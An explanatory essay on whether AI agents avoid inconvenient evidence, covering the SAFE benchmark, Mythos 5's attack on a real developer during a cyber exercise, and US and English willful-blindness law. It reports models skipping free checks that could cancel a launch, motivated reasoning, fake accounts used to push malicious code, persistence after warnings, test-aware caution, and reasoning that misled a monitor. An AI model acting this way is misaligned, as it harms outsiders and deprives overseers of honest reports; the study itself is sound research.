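The most direct evidence on existing models comes from SAFE (Safety-Aware Fact-Seeking Evaluation), the set of test scenarios behind Tafveez's finding that a 60-point deduction made models check less. SAFE tests models without training them. Each scenario gives a model a professional role, such as the clinical director responsible for an emergency triage assistant, and a launch decision to make.

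There are 900 scenarios, which combine five fields of work, three probabilities of a problem, four levels of severity, five cost conditions and three ways of presenting the evidence. In the first stage the model chooses whether to inspect the evidence or skip it and launch. A model that inspects goes on to a second stage, where it learns what the evidence contains and can halt, proceed, or proceed after a partial fix. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failure after launch loses 150, and a delayed or cancelled launch earns nothing. Tafveez ran every scenario five times on two models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6) and two from OpenAI (GPT-5.5 and o3). These are the inspection rates when a named safety report was available on request:

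| Model | Overall | Negligible severity | High severity | 10% chance of a problem | 70% chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 96.3% | 85% | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 51% | 98% | 60% | 81% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68.4% | 39% | Near 100% | 60% | 74% |
| o3 | 48.3% | 15% | 89% | 40% | 53% |

Severity affected whether models checked far more than probability did. Cost also had a large effect, except on Opus. When Tafveez took scenarios in which a model had skipped the evidence and made that evidence free, the model looked at it in 91 to 100 percent of them. The way the evidence was presented had little effect in most scenarios, but in borderline ones, replacing a vague offer of background records with the possibility of a named report changed 48 to 80 percent of decisions.

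To judge whether a model looked too little, it helps to know how often it should have looked if it cared only about points. Let p be the chance of a problem and c the cost of looking, and assume that every undiscovered problem makes the launch fail. Skipping then earns 100(1 − p) − 150p on average. Looking, and halting if there is a problem, earns 100(1 − p) − c. Looking is better when:

c < 150p

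A model should therefore give up as many as 15 points to look when the chance of a problem is 10 percent, 60 when it is 40 percent, and 105 when it is 70 percent. SAFE's numerical penalties for looking were 0, 10, 30 and 60 points, so a model following this rule would look in half of the cases at the lowest probability and in all of them at the highest. Apart from Opus, which looked almost every time at any probability, the models increased their rate of looking by only 13 to 21 percentage points. At the highest probability, o3 looked in about half of the cases.

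But the rule's assumption is too strong for many of the scenarios. A "negligible" problem in SAFE is a mislabeled setting in a document, which is unlikely to make a launch fail. If a known problem has less than a 40 percent chance of causing a failure, launching anyway earns more than halting, so the report can't change the best decision and spending points on it is wasteful. If medium and high-severity problems always cause failure and milder ones never do, the best inspection rate across the numerical costs is between 38 and 54 percent, depending on what the model does when inspection is free but makes no difference. The rate for o3 falls inside that range, although the comparison is rough because the measured rates appear to include a fifth cost condition with no fixed price. By this standard, Opus inspects more often than the points justify.

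So o3's low overall rate is not evidence of a defect. It isn't evidence of strategic ignorance either, because in most of SAFE a model gains nothing by not knowing. A failure loses the model 150 points whether or not it looked, so N equals K in the manager's terms, and a model that finds a problem has no duty to act on it before launching. Unsurprisingly, when Tafveez had another AI model sort the reasons given for skipping, 99 to 100 percent weighed drawbacks against benefits and none treated ignorance as an advantage.

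Models that checked didn't always respond usefully either. All four usually halted when the finding called for it, with o3 doing so in 88 percent of such cases and both Claude models in 100 percent. But when models chose a partial fix, it was often too vague for anyone to verify. The AI model sorting the reasons labeled 94 percent of o3's partial fixes and 91 percent of GPT-5.5's as too vague, compared with 20 percent of Sonnet's. Those labels are approximate, since one of two human reviewers agreed with only 68 percent of the labels at this stage.

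### When finding a problem can cancel the launch

A smaller experiment within the same study did make knowledge costly. Tafveez took 50 scenarios and varied what would happen if the model reviewed old project records and found a problem. These were the inspection rates of o3 and Sonnet when the review was free:

| What follows if the review finds a concern | o3 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| The model may do as it thinks best | 100% | 100% |
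| It must address the concern before launch | 86% | 96% |
| It must address the concern, which may delay or cancel the project | 40% | 90% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus looked every time, even under threat of cancellation. Tafveez concludes that models mostly avoid the cost of looking and threats to their payoff, rather than the duty that comes with knowing, and that this weakens the case for strategic ignorance.

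Whether that conclusion holds for o3 depends on what triggers the cancellation. The prompt attaches the duty to a review that turns up "actionable concerns", and only then warns that "This may delay or cancel the project." A review that finds nothing doesn't affect the launch, so looking can lose o3 points only if it reveals something. If merely asking for the records could cancel the project, a model might skip them for the same reason that it avoids a 60-point deduction.

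The hospital manager is in that position. The manager avoids this duty because it would mean losing the launch, not because of a general dislike of duties. A duty with no downside would deter neither the manager nor a model trying to score points, so the duty deters them because it threatens the payoff. The intermediate version of the prompt doesn't cleanly separate the duty from that threat either, since every version included the rule that a delayed launch earns nothing, and having to fix a problem before launch could easily cause a delay.

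By the free-check criterion, o3 behaved strategically in this experiment. It always made the free check when a finding had no consequences, but declined it 60 percent of the time when a finding could cancel the launch. Sonnet showed a slight tendency in the same direction, and GPT-5.5 and Opus showed none. An agent can meet this criterion when skipping the check is a bad choice. Even if a discovery always cancelled the project, skipping would earn o3 more points only if an undiscovered problem had less than a 40 percent chance of causing a failure. Similarly, the manager benefits from not looking only while the expected sanction for unknowing harm is smaller than the value of the launch.

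A further test supports this reading. Tafveez took 25 cases in which o3 had skipped the records when it had a duty to fix what it found, and removed the duty. o3 then looked at the records in 64 percent of them. With the same change, Sonnet looked in 8 percent of its cases and GPT-5.5 in none. Some of these cases also deducted 60 points for looking, which could explain why more decisions didn't change.

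Some results count against the idea that AI agents learn to avoid checking. With a 60-point charge in place, adding the duty and the risk of cancellation made models look more often. GPT-5.5 looked in 55 percent of cases, up from 33, and Opus in 96 percent, up from 72. In another condition, requesting the report was enough to trigger a mandatory review that might end the project. Three of the models still looked almost every time, and o3 looked more than it had before, although a model protecting its payoff should have looked less. Tafveez suggests that this kind of language can make a check seem like required procedure rather than an option. If so, the wording of a duty could matter as much as the burden it imposes, and an organization might get a model to check more often by describing the check as a normal step.

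o3 may also have misread the prompt and taken "this" to mean that reviewing the records could cancel the project. How o3 behaved when asking really could cancel the project makes a misreading less likely, but the two conditions used different wording and scenarios. The 40 percent rate shows that a model can avoid a free check because of what it might find. But Tafveez chose some of the 50 scenarios because models had skipped evidence in similar ones, so the rate doesn't measure how often o3 or other models do this in general.

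SAFE has other limits as a test of agents. Each decision to look is a single reply to a prompt that states the option, the penalty for looking and the odds, whereas a working agent has to notice for itself that something needs checking. The points are only numbers in the prompt and don't change the model's weights, so SAFE can't show whether models learned any of these habits from reward. The models' explanations are also a poor guide to what caused their choices. Sonnet mentioned a raised probability in at least 92 percent of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30 percent of cases, while models often failed to mention that a change in how the choice was presented had reversed their decision. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

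### Looking and then misreading the evidence

Training might also leave an agent's checking intact but distort the conclusions it draws. Motivated reasoning favors a convenient conclusion over the one the evidence supports. An agent that does this can open every report and still fail to recognize a reason to stop.

Reward could encourage this much as it could discourage checking. Many models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. If the score depends only on the action, training strengthens whatever reasoning tends to come before high-scoring actions, whether or not it is sound. *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025) reports that motivated reasoning can emerge in ordinary reward training that puts no direct pressure on the chain of thought. The experiments gave models goals during testing that conflicted with what training had rewarded. As training progressed,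 the models moved from genuine reasoning toward arguments that justified the rewarded behavior, across five tasks.

This study is the closest to a training experiment on the subject, but it measured how models justified their actions, not whether they looked for evidence first. It also used another AI model to judge how genuine the reasoning was, which is less reliable than recording whether an agent opened a file.

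### Whether agents checked that their targets were real

Several incidents in 2026 let investigators study the same problem in agents working on long tasks. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was assessing the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with a capture-the-flag exercise. The model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access and that the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations.

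In the worst case, the model tried to plant malicious code in the software project of a real developer who had no connection to the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it had not adequately verified that the project was related to its target. It submitted the code anyway, used fake accounts to press for approval, and continued after an outside developer warned that the code was malicious.

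Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues investigated the attack for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They restarted the task from a summary of the model's earlier work, changed the summary's contents, and used a simulator in place of the internet. They also stopped the model at various points to ask it whether the developer was real.

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence but drew bad inferences from it. In 90 percent of its answers, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the developer was an invented character, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 17 percent, it argued that a genuine exercise would never authorize an attack on an outsider, so this target must belong to the exercise. That assumes the attack was authorized, which was the point in doubt. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument,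 all for the conclusion that the developer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable models from the same company did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation.

Mythos 5 never concluded that the developer was real, even when the investigators told it to find out and report back. Other models given the same instruction concluded that the developer was real in most runs. The investigators caution that the experiment's environment was itself simulated, so it is hard to say what a reasonable model should have concluded. Still, an inspection rate would have counted a check in every run without showing that the check could not change Mythos 5's answer.

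The longer Mythos 5 pursued the attack, the more often it answered that the developer was simulated. Another AI model reviewed what Mythos 5 had seen during 25 of these runs. It judged that the new evidence pointed away from any link with the exercise in 18 runs and toward a link in one.

If Mythos 5 had been avoiding a fact that would have stopped it, supplying that fact should have stopped it. Järviniemi and colleagues added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, including that the attack would affect real people. After about four, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack was harmful and out of bounds. Yet with all 16, it continued attacking in every run. It mostly stopped only when they added an explicit instruction not to attack, and even then it went ahead in three of 25 runs. Ignorance therefore did not explain why Mythos 5 kept attacking, and in this respect it resembled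 the officials in the bribery experiment who looked at the facts and took the money anyway.

The picture is more mixed in a September report by Anthropic on four other incidents, in which a configuration error had connected supposedly isolated exercises to the internet. It examined three of them in depth:

| Model | What it did about the evidence | What happened when the evidence was clearer |
|---|---|---|
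| Claude Mythos 5 | Kept describing the internet as simulated despite strong signs that it was real | It carried on until the evidence was unambiguous |
| An internal research model | Spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, but misread the results | It stopped when it realized its mistake, though it kept attacking in most reruns |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Recognized that its target was a real company, but almost never tested whether it was allowed to attack it | It attacked much less often when there were signs that it had no authorization |

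Opus 4.7 comes closest to skipping a check that mattered. The fictional company in its exercise shared a name with a real one, and the model assumed that the real company was a permitted target. It attacked less when it saw signs that this was wrong, so looking for such signs might have prevented the harm. This doesn't show that the omission was strategic. The instructions didn't list which systems were in scope, so there may have been no easy way to check, and an agent can fail to question an assumption without gaining from it. A test for strategic avoidance would rerun the task with an easy way to confirm the target and vary only what the agent would lose if the target turned out to be off limits.

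Many agents never seem to have considered whether the attack could harm real people. In Järviniemi and colleagues' reruns, models wrote about this possibility in 11 to 57 percent of the runs in which they continued the attack. A chain of thought can leave things out, so some models may have considered this without writing it down.

According to XenoSpectrum's account of the two October reports, models attacked less if they recognized the harm early, but almost never stopped once they had begun. A check late in a long task may therefore be much less useful than the same check at the start.

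Convenient reasoning can also mislead the people and programs supervising an agent. Anthropic found that one kind of monitor, which reads an agent's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident in the September report because the reasoning persuaded it that nothing real was at stake. The reasoning could serve as an excuse even if the model didn't intend it to. The model also admitted possible harm more readily when Anthropic told it that outside observers wouldn't see the reply.

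It is unclear whether reward training caused any of this. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that it favored models that reach conclusions convenient for finishing a task, but they had no access to the training data and describe their evidence as indirect. Anthropic, which did have access, found biased reasoning in transcripts from reward training, but the rate didn't rise as training went on, and Anthropic identified no single root cause. This counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis for these models, but it doesn't conflict with *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, where the models' goals in testing clashed with what training had rewarded. It also doesn't rule out that agents learn to skip checks, because Anthropic counted bad arguments, and an agent may not need a bad argument to skip a check.

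### What a better test would need

A convincing test would give the agent a real task instead of asking it whether to look. The hospital agent could admit patients over many steps, with the allergy page one click away, no penalty for opening it, and no prompt to do so. The researchers would count the clicks in the software's log, so the result wouldn't depend on the agent's explanation of its own behavior.

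The researchers would then change only what happens when an agent finds a conflict, as the hospital could do with its nurses. In one version, the agent would have to call a doctor and might lose credit for the admission. In the other, it would pass the conflict to someone else and keep the credit. An agent might look less in the first version simply because the instructions are longer or more alarming. To test for this, the researchers could add a version in which merely opening the page carries the same risk of lost credit, and another in which the rules are equally long but harmless.

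Some agents should receive the information without having to ask for it. If an agent admits patients despite a conflict shown on its screen, in the same way that Mythos 5 carried on despite 16 clarifications, getting it to look won't help. When an agent does look, a fresh copy of the same model could read the same page with no task to finish. Anthropic did something similar with Mythos 5 and found that separate copies were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system than the copy carrying out the attack. Such a gap distinguishes biased reading from an inability to understand the evidence.

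Testing the prediction about reward requires training. Researchers could take identical copies of a small model that checks about half the time, since the predicted effect is weakest in models that almost always check. They would penalize the first copy equally for harm whether or not it had checked, and the second only for harm it caused knowingly. They would penalize the third neither for harm nor for finding a problem, to show how much checking changes during training without those penalties. The prediction is that the second copy will come to check less than the first. The researchers should measure this on new tasks where checking is free, and keep measuring during training to see whether the agent learns to stop after finding a problem before it learns not to check.

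Tests of agents are also informative only if the agents behave as they would outside a test, which is getting harder to ensure. Järviniemi and colleagues ran 100 further simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, and Opus 5.5 never did. But Mythos 5 seldom wrote that its conduct might be being tested, and newer Anthropic models did so much more often, so their improvement could partly reflect caution under observation. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated. An agent that suspects a test may open the allergy page every time, so researchers would need to report inspection rates separately for runs where it showed no suspicion and compare them with logs of free checks from ordinary use.

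## The legal test for willful blindness

Courts use the doctrine of willful blindness when a defendant's ignorance may be genuine but looks deliberate. To learn why someone skipped a check, an experimenter can rerun the situation and change the consequences of knowing, but a court can only examine one past event, and the defendant has a strong reason to claim ignorance.

The willful blindness doctrine matters because many laws apply only to people who act knowingly. In the hospital manager's calculation, it allows a court to impose K, the sanction for knowing harm, even if the manager never looked.

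### The copied fryer

The US Supreme Court set out the test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the French company SEB held a US patent on a home deep fryer whose outside stays cool. In 1997 the American company Sunbeam asked Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, to supply it with fryers. Pentalpha bought an SEB fryer in Hong Kong and copied everything except its cosmetic features. It then hired a lawyer to check whether it could legally sell its fryer, but didn't tell him that it had copied the design. The lawyer failed to find SEB's patent and wrote that the fryer infringed none of the patents he had found.

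SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing Sunbeam and other sellers to infringe SEB's patent. No direct evidence showed that Pentalpha knew of the patent before April 1998, when Sunbeam told it about an earlier lawsuit. But an appeals court upheld the jury's verdict against Pentalpha because the company "deliberately disregarded a known risk" that SEB had a patent. The Supreme Court then decided that inducement requires knowledge of the infringement.

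By eight votes to one, the Supreme Court rejected that standard but kept the verdict. Justice Samuel Alito's opinion gives willful blindness two requirements:

- The defendant personally thought the fact was highly probable.
- The defendant deliberately did something to avoid finding out.

The first requirement is subjective, so it isn't enough that a reasonable person would have suspected something.

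The lower court's standard was too loose in both respects. A known risk can be small, since any manufacturer knows that a new product might infringe a patent. People can also be indifferent to a risk without trying to avoid learning about it.

Pentalpha's conduct met the stricter test. The company had researched the market and thought SEB's design was worth copying. Its chief executive, John Sham, was named as an inventor on many US patents and knew that products made for sale abroad usually carry no US patent markings. Alito found it most telling that Sham did not tell the lawyer the product was a copy of SEB's, and could think of no motive for this "other than to manufacture a claim of plausible deniability".

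Sham could have told the lawyer for free, so he also fails the free-check test. He paid for a check but withheld the fact that would have made it useful. An AI developer could do the same by hiring an outside auditor without mentioning the incidents its staff had reported. The audit would then be poor evidence that the developer wanted to know.

Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented. "Willful blindness is not knowledge," he wrote, and judges shouldn't stretch a law about knowledge by analogy. He pointed out that someone can see a high probability of infringement and still conclude that there is none. He also doubted that avoiding knowledge is always as bad as having it. He thought it far from obvious that a lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying on the witness stand is as culpable as one who knowingly arranges the lie. He suggested that the answer might depend on why the first lawyer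 stayed ignorant.

Kennedy also thought the Court didn't need the doctrine. Juries usually have to infer what someone knew from how they behaved, and efforts to avoid confirming a fact can be evidence that the person already knew it. Such evidence would help prove the knowledge of a defendant who is lying about being ignorant, but not of one who managed to stay ignorant.

### Jewell and the Model Penal Code

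Kennedy had lost a similar argument 35 years earlier in *United States v. Jewell*, as a judge on the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Browning (1976) wrote the majority opinion. Jewell had driven a car into the United States with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. He testified that a stranger in a Tijuana bar had offered him $100 to drive the car across the border, and that he didn't know the drugs were there. The trial judge told the jurors they could convict Jewell even if he was unaware of the marijuana, as long as his ignorance was "solely and entirely" the result of a conscious purpose to avoid learning the truth.

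Browning upheld the conviction. He considered deliberate ignorance and positive knowledge equally culpable, and he argued that people ordinarily say they "know" things they are less than certain of. A practical reason was that many couriers can truthfully say they have no positive knowledge of what they are carrying, and drug traffickers would exploit that if it were a defense.

Browning took the meaning of "know" from the Model Penal Code, a model criminal statute drafted by the American Law Institute. Under the Code, people know a fact if they are aware of a "high probability" that it exists, unless they actually believe that it doesn't.

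Kennedy and three other judges accepted the Code's rule but thought the jury instruction departed from it. The trial judge hadn't told the jurors that Jewell must have been aware of a high probability of drugs, or that they had to acquit him if he actually believed there were none. The instruction also allowed them to convict someone who was truly ignorant. Kennedy gave the example of a child on vacation in Mexico whose mother hands him a gift-wrapped package. The child may deliberately take it home without learning what is inside, but he is innocent unless he is aware of a high probability that it contains drugs.

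The *Global-Tech* test includes the high probability that Kennedy had found missing, but it also requires deliberate avoidance, which the Code's definition of knowledge does not. Under the Code, a manager who thinks that an AI agent is very probably harming patients therefore knows it, even if the manager has done nothing to stay ignorant. Under *Global-Tech*, a court would also need evidence that the manager had deliberately avoided confirming it.

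### When failing to ask is enough

It is often hard to tell whether someone who merely didn't ask was avoiding the answer. *United States v. Giovanetti* (Posner, 1990) concerned a landlord, Nicholas Janis, whose tenants used his house to take illegal bets by telephone. The house was a short way down a side street off Janis's route to work, and prosecutors argued that he could easily have driven past to see what was going on.

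Posner, writing for the Seventh Circuit (the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin), held that this was not willful blindness. Janis would have been willfully blind if the house had stood on the main road and he had changed his route for fear of what he might see. He lacked curiosity, but "he did nothing to prevent the truth from being communicated to him". The trial judge should therefore not have given the jury the "ostrich instruction", which allows jurors to treat deliberate avoidance as knowledge. Posner warned that jurors may use that instruction to convict people who were only careless.

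He did leave room for "purely psychological avoidance", where someone takes no outward action but suppresses their normal curiosity by an effort of will. In an earlier case, a defendant resolutely refused to find out for sure whether some scotch was stolen.

Nobody can observe an effort of will, and the Seventh Circuit has since criticized that wording because it makes judges sound like psychologists. In August 2026 the court gave more weight to the warnings a defendant had received and the duties of her job. The case, *United States v. Carrie Musselman* (LAW.co, 2026), concerned a chiropractor who owned a medical practice in Illinois. The practice billed Medicare, a US government health insurance program, for pain-relief devices under a code for surgical implants, but staff stuck the devices to patients' ears, and they fell off after about a week. Each one cost the practice $500 or less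 and brought in about $6,500.

Six employees separately raised concerns about the code. Musselman wrote to the manufacturer, which referred her to one of its consultants, who said the code was correct. But a consulting firm and an article that an employee had sent her had both warned against relying on sellers for billing advice. The court held that defendants can't protect themselves by taking steps "obviously not going to produce real answers". Musselman could have asked Medicare or an independent expert.

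As the owner, who also oversaw billing, she had a "heightened" obligation to follow up warnings. Her failure to ask "natural and obvious questions" could therefore count as avoidance, and the court upheld her convictions. However, the trial judge had called the decision to give the ostrich instruction a "close call", and appeals courts defer to trial judges on such decisions. The court also said that people don't have to investigate every possibility.

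Someone whose job is to supervise an AI system and who keeps getting warnings about it resembles Musselman more than Janis. Asking the vendor whether everything is fine would probably not help them much if their own staff had given them reasons to doubt the answer.

### Whether avoiding knowledge is as bad as having it

Browning assumed that the willfully blind are as culpable as people who know. The legal philosopher Alex Sarch has examined that claim in detail. *Excerpt from Criminally Ignorant* (Sarch, 2019) describes a carmaker's chief executive who suspects that middle managers are faking emissions tests. When advisers offer to investigate, the executive tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters and never to mention the matter again.

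To judge whether the executive is as culpable as someone who knows, Sarch compares him with a counterpart who knows about the fraud but is otherwise identical. A secretary whose boss bullies her into helping with a fraud may deserve little blame even though she knows what she is doing. If it were enough to be as culpable as she is, a court could treat a slightly careless accountant as a knowing participant in a client's fraud.

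Sarch thinks that, even with the right comparison, the two are equally culpable only in some cases. His condition, quoted in Webster (2021), is that the ignorance must involve "a sufficiently culpable breach of the duty to reasonably inform oneself". *Review of Criminally Ignorant* explains that this duty begins only when someone suspects that the troubling fact is true. It rests on the idea that people are culpable to the extent that their actions show too little regard for interests the law protects. The carmaker's executive shows too little regard by turning down an easy chance to find out, and again by carrying on despite the suspicion. Together, these can make the executive as culpable as someone who knew about the fraud and carried on.

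Sarch finds the Model Penal Code's threshold both too strict and too loose. Someone who thinks there is a 30 or 40 percent chance that a suitcase contains drugs, and deliberately doesn't look, is willfully ignorant but isn't aware of a high probability. Someone who puts the chance at 60 percent and has no feasible way to check would count as knowing, even though they didn't deliberately avoid checking.

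The *Global-Tech* test also requires a high probability, so it has the first of these faults. It would miss the hospital manager in the earlier calculation, who thought there was a 20 percent chance of a safety problem and still gained by leaving the audit unopened. The share of traced harms that courts treat as knowing, q, would be zero for that manager. Sarch suggests that the required strength of suspicion might depend on how much harm is at stake, and a 20 percent chance that an AI system is endangering patients seems like ample reason to read a report.

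John Child, a criminal law scholar at the University of Birmingham, accepts much of this but rejects the last step. In *Knowledge by any other name* (2021), he argues that avoiding a hard decision about whether to break the law is different from knowingly making that decision. Someone who avoids it may deserve a heavier punishment than someone who is merely reckless, but a court that convicts them of acting knowingly misdescribes what they did. Child would prefer separate offences, or offences that name willful ignorance as an alternative to knowledge.

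Child also worries that Sarch's duty could make many reckless people count as knowing, because most people who run a risk could stop and check. For example, if an arsonist realizes that there may be people inside the building they plan to burn down, a court might treat the arsonist as knowing that it was occupied unless they had searched every room. Sarch allows the duty to give way when checking would be too harmful or burdensome, but Child replies that if going ahead would be reckless anyway, it will seldom be reasonable to do so without checking.

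The experiments on sharing money lend Child some support, because some people took the larger sum only when they could avoid finding out what it cost someone else. Sarch's matched pair may therefore be less common than it appears, since a person who needs ignorance to act badly might not do so if they knew the facts.

That is a reason to label the two differently, and perhaps to blame them differently, but it doesn't rebut Browning's practical point. A courier who avoids looking still delivers the drugs, even if he would have refused to carry them knowingly, and a lighter penalty for not looking would still give traffickers a reason to keep couriers ignorant.

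### Unread alerts, from knowledge to strict liability

Willful blindness is a legal standard between recklessness and knowledge. Suppose the hospital's AI agent has stopped opening patients' allergy pages, and monitoring software has sent 30 alerts about it to the manager in charge. The agent then admits a patient who has a severe allergic reaction to a drug. Three managers in this position might have left the alerts unread for different reasons. One never noticed them because an email filter had moved them to another folder. Another saw them arrive, thought the agent was very probably skipping the allergy pages, and didn't open them. A third had the same suspicion and got the IT department to switch the alerts off.

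| Standard | What a court would ask | Never noticed | Suspected, left unopened | Suspected, had them switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Was the manager practically certain of the problem? | No | No, unless the suspicion amounted to near certainty | No, unless the suspicion amounted to near certainty |
| Willful blindness | Did the manager think it highly probable and deliberately avoid confirming it? | No | Possibly | Probably |
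| Recklessness | Did the manager knowingly take a substantial and unjustified risk? | No | Probably | Probably |
| Negligence | Should the manager have known of the risk? | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| Strict liability | Did the agent cause the kind of harm the law covers? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the Model Penal Code's definition, both managers who suspected the problem would count as knowing about it. Constructive knowledge, which the law attributes to people because they should have known, is similar to negligence and could apply even to the manager who never noticed.

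The manager who left the alerts unopened is the hardest to classify. Posner might have seen only a lack of curiosity, but this manager had 30 unopened alerts, and Janis had no comparable warnings about his tenants. The *Musselman* decision makes willful blindness easier to establish here, because the manager was responsible for the agent and ignored repeated warnings.

Switching the alerts off is deliberate, but the reason matters. If the software sent 200 alerts a day and nearly all were false, the manager may have wanted to stop the interruptions. A court could ask whether the manager switched off every type of alert that was usually false or only the allergy alerts, and whether anyone arranged another way to catch allergy problems.

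Another manager might intend to read the alerts but put it off every day for a month. Sarch doesn't count forgetting or distraction as willful, because the person never decided not to look. But his earlier article, *Beyond Willful Ignorance* (2017), argued that the law does too little about lawyers, accountants and other professionals who recklessly let their ignorance continue. It proposed that courts treat some people who do this repeatedly as if they knew. Child objects that separate failures are hard to tell apart. Ignoring 30 alerts might be 30 failures to check or one long failure.

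The doctrine also works poorly when nobody sets up alerts. Managers can then remain ignorant without switching anything off, so a court looking for a deliberate act of avoidance would have to examine the decisions of whoever designed or bought the system, perhaps made years earlier.

### The doctrine in English law

English judges developed willful blindness before American ones did, and English courts still use it. The English scholar Glanville Williams, whom Browning quotes, applied it to someone who becomes suspicious but "deliberately omits to make further enquiries" to stay ignorant. The manager who left the alerts unopened fits this description because an omission is enough, whereas *Global-Tech* requires deliberate actions. The practical difference may be small, since Williams also wrote that courts should find willful blindness only where they can almost say that the defendant actually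 knew, and Alito quoted him on that point.

Child explains that recklessness and knowledge are further apart in English law than under the Model Penal Code, so treating an ignorant person as a knowing one is a bigger step. He points to "failure to prevent" offences as another way to deal with companies. These can make a company liable for not stopping certain wrongdoing by people who work for it, without proof that its managers knew, so an English prosecutor using such an offence wouldn't have to show why the alerts went unread.

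### What companies and users know about their AI

Rules that depend on knowledge already cause trouble when people don't check what an AI system has written. Christiansen's summary in *Seventh Circuit Update* describes *Dec v. Mullin*, a 2026 appeal in which the court addressed the use of AI in a brief that cited nonexistent cases and included a false quotation. The circuit's rules forbid lawyers to "knowingly" misquote or miscite authorities, but a lawyer who never looks up a citation may not know that it is fake.

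The court warned all lawyers to check their citations and quotations, so a lawyer can hardly deny knowing that AI systems get these wrong. But knowing that AI invents citations is closer to knowing of a risk than to believing that a particular brief very probably contains a fake one. A lawyer who files without checking would therefore look reckless or negligent under the *Global-Tech* definitions, and would look willfully blind only if something about that brief had made the lawyer strongly suspect a fake citation.

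Unread logs raise a similar problem for companies. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes two ways in which US law holds companies responsible. A company can be liable for what its employees do in the course of their work, and courts can attribute the intent of senior officials to the company. Both start with a person, so if nobody has read a log, there is nobody whose knowledge of it a court could attribute to the company, and actual knowledge would be hard to prove. The company might still be negligent for not reading the log, or willfully blind if an executive strongly suspected what was in it and told staff not to read it.

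Sarch would go further, arguing that when employees culpably keep colleagues from learning something, courts should be able to treat the company as knowing it. That could apply to lawyers who block studies because of what the studies might show, as former researchers allege happened at Meta. It wouldn't apply to the earlier example in which a lawyer, an analyst and a department head each acted in good faith when they weakened a finding about elderly patients.

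### What an AI agent has read

Suppose instead that the hospital's AI agent opened the allergy page, recorded a conflict and admitted the patient anyway. If a nurse had read the page, a court would generally treat the hospital as knowing what the nurse learned on the job. But Mukherjee and Chang explain that an AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense. Legal agency requires consent and duties between two legal persons, and current law treats an AI system as property. The rule that covers the nurse therefore doesn't clearly apply to the AI agent.

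*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) argues that people shouldn't be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. If an AI agent makes a contract for someone, that person shouldn't be able to object that they didn't know what it was doing. A Connecticut statute the paper cites already allows software agents to form a contract even if no individual was aware of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms.

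That settles who is bound by the contract, but it doesn't mean the user knew the terms. The difference matters most in criminal law. An agent might read thousands of pages in an afternoon, and if its user counted as knowing all of them, a court could convict the user over a fact no human had seen. Companies would also have a reason to let their agents read less and keep shorter logs. For the hospital, a more workable question is whether it should have set up the agent to pass any allergy conflict to a doctor. That question is about reasonable care, so a court can answer it without deciding what the hospital knew.

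### Whether an agent can be willfully blind

In Tafveez's experiment, OpenAI's o3 often declined a free check if a finding could cancel the launch. That meets the free-check test, but it doesn't make o3 willfully blind in law. The *Global-Tech* test requires a subjective belief and a deliberate effort to avoid the truth, and Mukherjee and Chang maintain that an AI system can't have the guilty mind that criminal law requires. No one can sue or prosecute o3 either.

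The people behind the agent may not be willfully blind either. Mukherjee and Chang give the example of a user who asks an AI agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's general request is not evidence of specific knowledge or willful blindness, because the user may not have known that anything was wrong. If an agent learns to avoid checks without anyone noticing, no human may have had the suspicion that the doctrine requires.

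Prosecutors may then charge the person closest to the harm. After an Uber self-driving test car killed someone in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for holding the company criminally liable, but they charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Federal investigators had found that the driver was distracted and failed to monitor the road. The driver was an overseer who didn't look, but because of distraction rather than willful blindness.

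Ayres and Balkin propose that courts presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions, instead of asking what a program actually intended. Where a law requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human, the people who design, maintain and use an AI program would have to meet a standard of reasonable care. The law considers people's mental states partly to protect their liberty and to avoid deterring them from innocent conduct, such as speaking in public. Ayres and Balkin argue that these reasons don't apply to software, because it has no liberty to protect and can't be frightened away from innocent conduct.

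The people and companies who would pay do have such interests, and a hospital that fears liability might give up an agent that saves lives. Ayres and Balkin answer partly that the standard requires only reasonable care, and partly that those who impose risks on others should bear the cost. Their approach would cover a developer who scored the hospital agent on completed admissions and never tested whether it skipped the allergy page, whatever the developer suspected. But finding the developer unreasonable wouldn't show whether they had overlooked the problem or preferred not to know.

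Mukherjee and Chang propose a way to use an AI system's behavior as evidence about the people responsible for it, without making the system a legal person. Under their framework, Operational Agency, courts would treat the system's pursuit of goals as a stand-in for intent, its predictions as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety design as a stand-in for the standard of care. They would then diagram how developers, companies and users each contributed to the harm.

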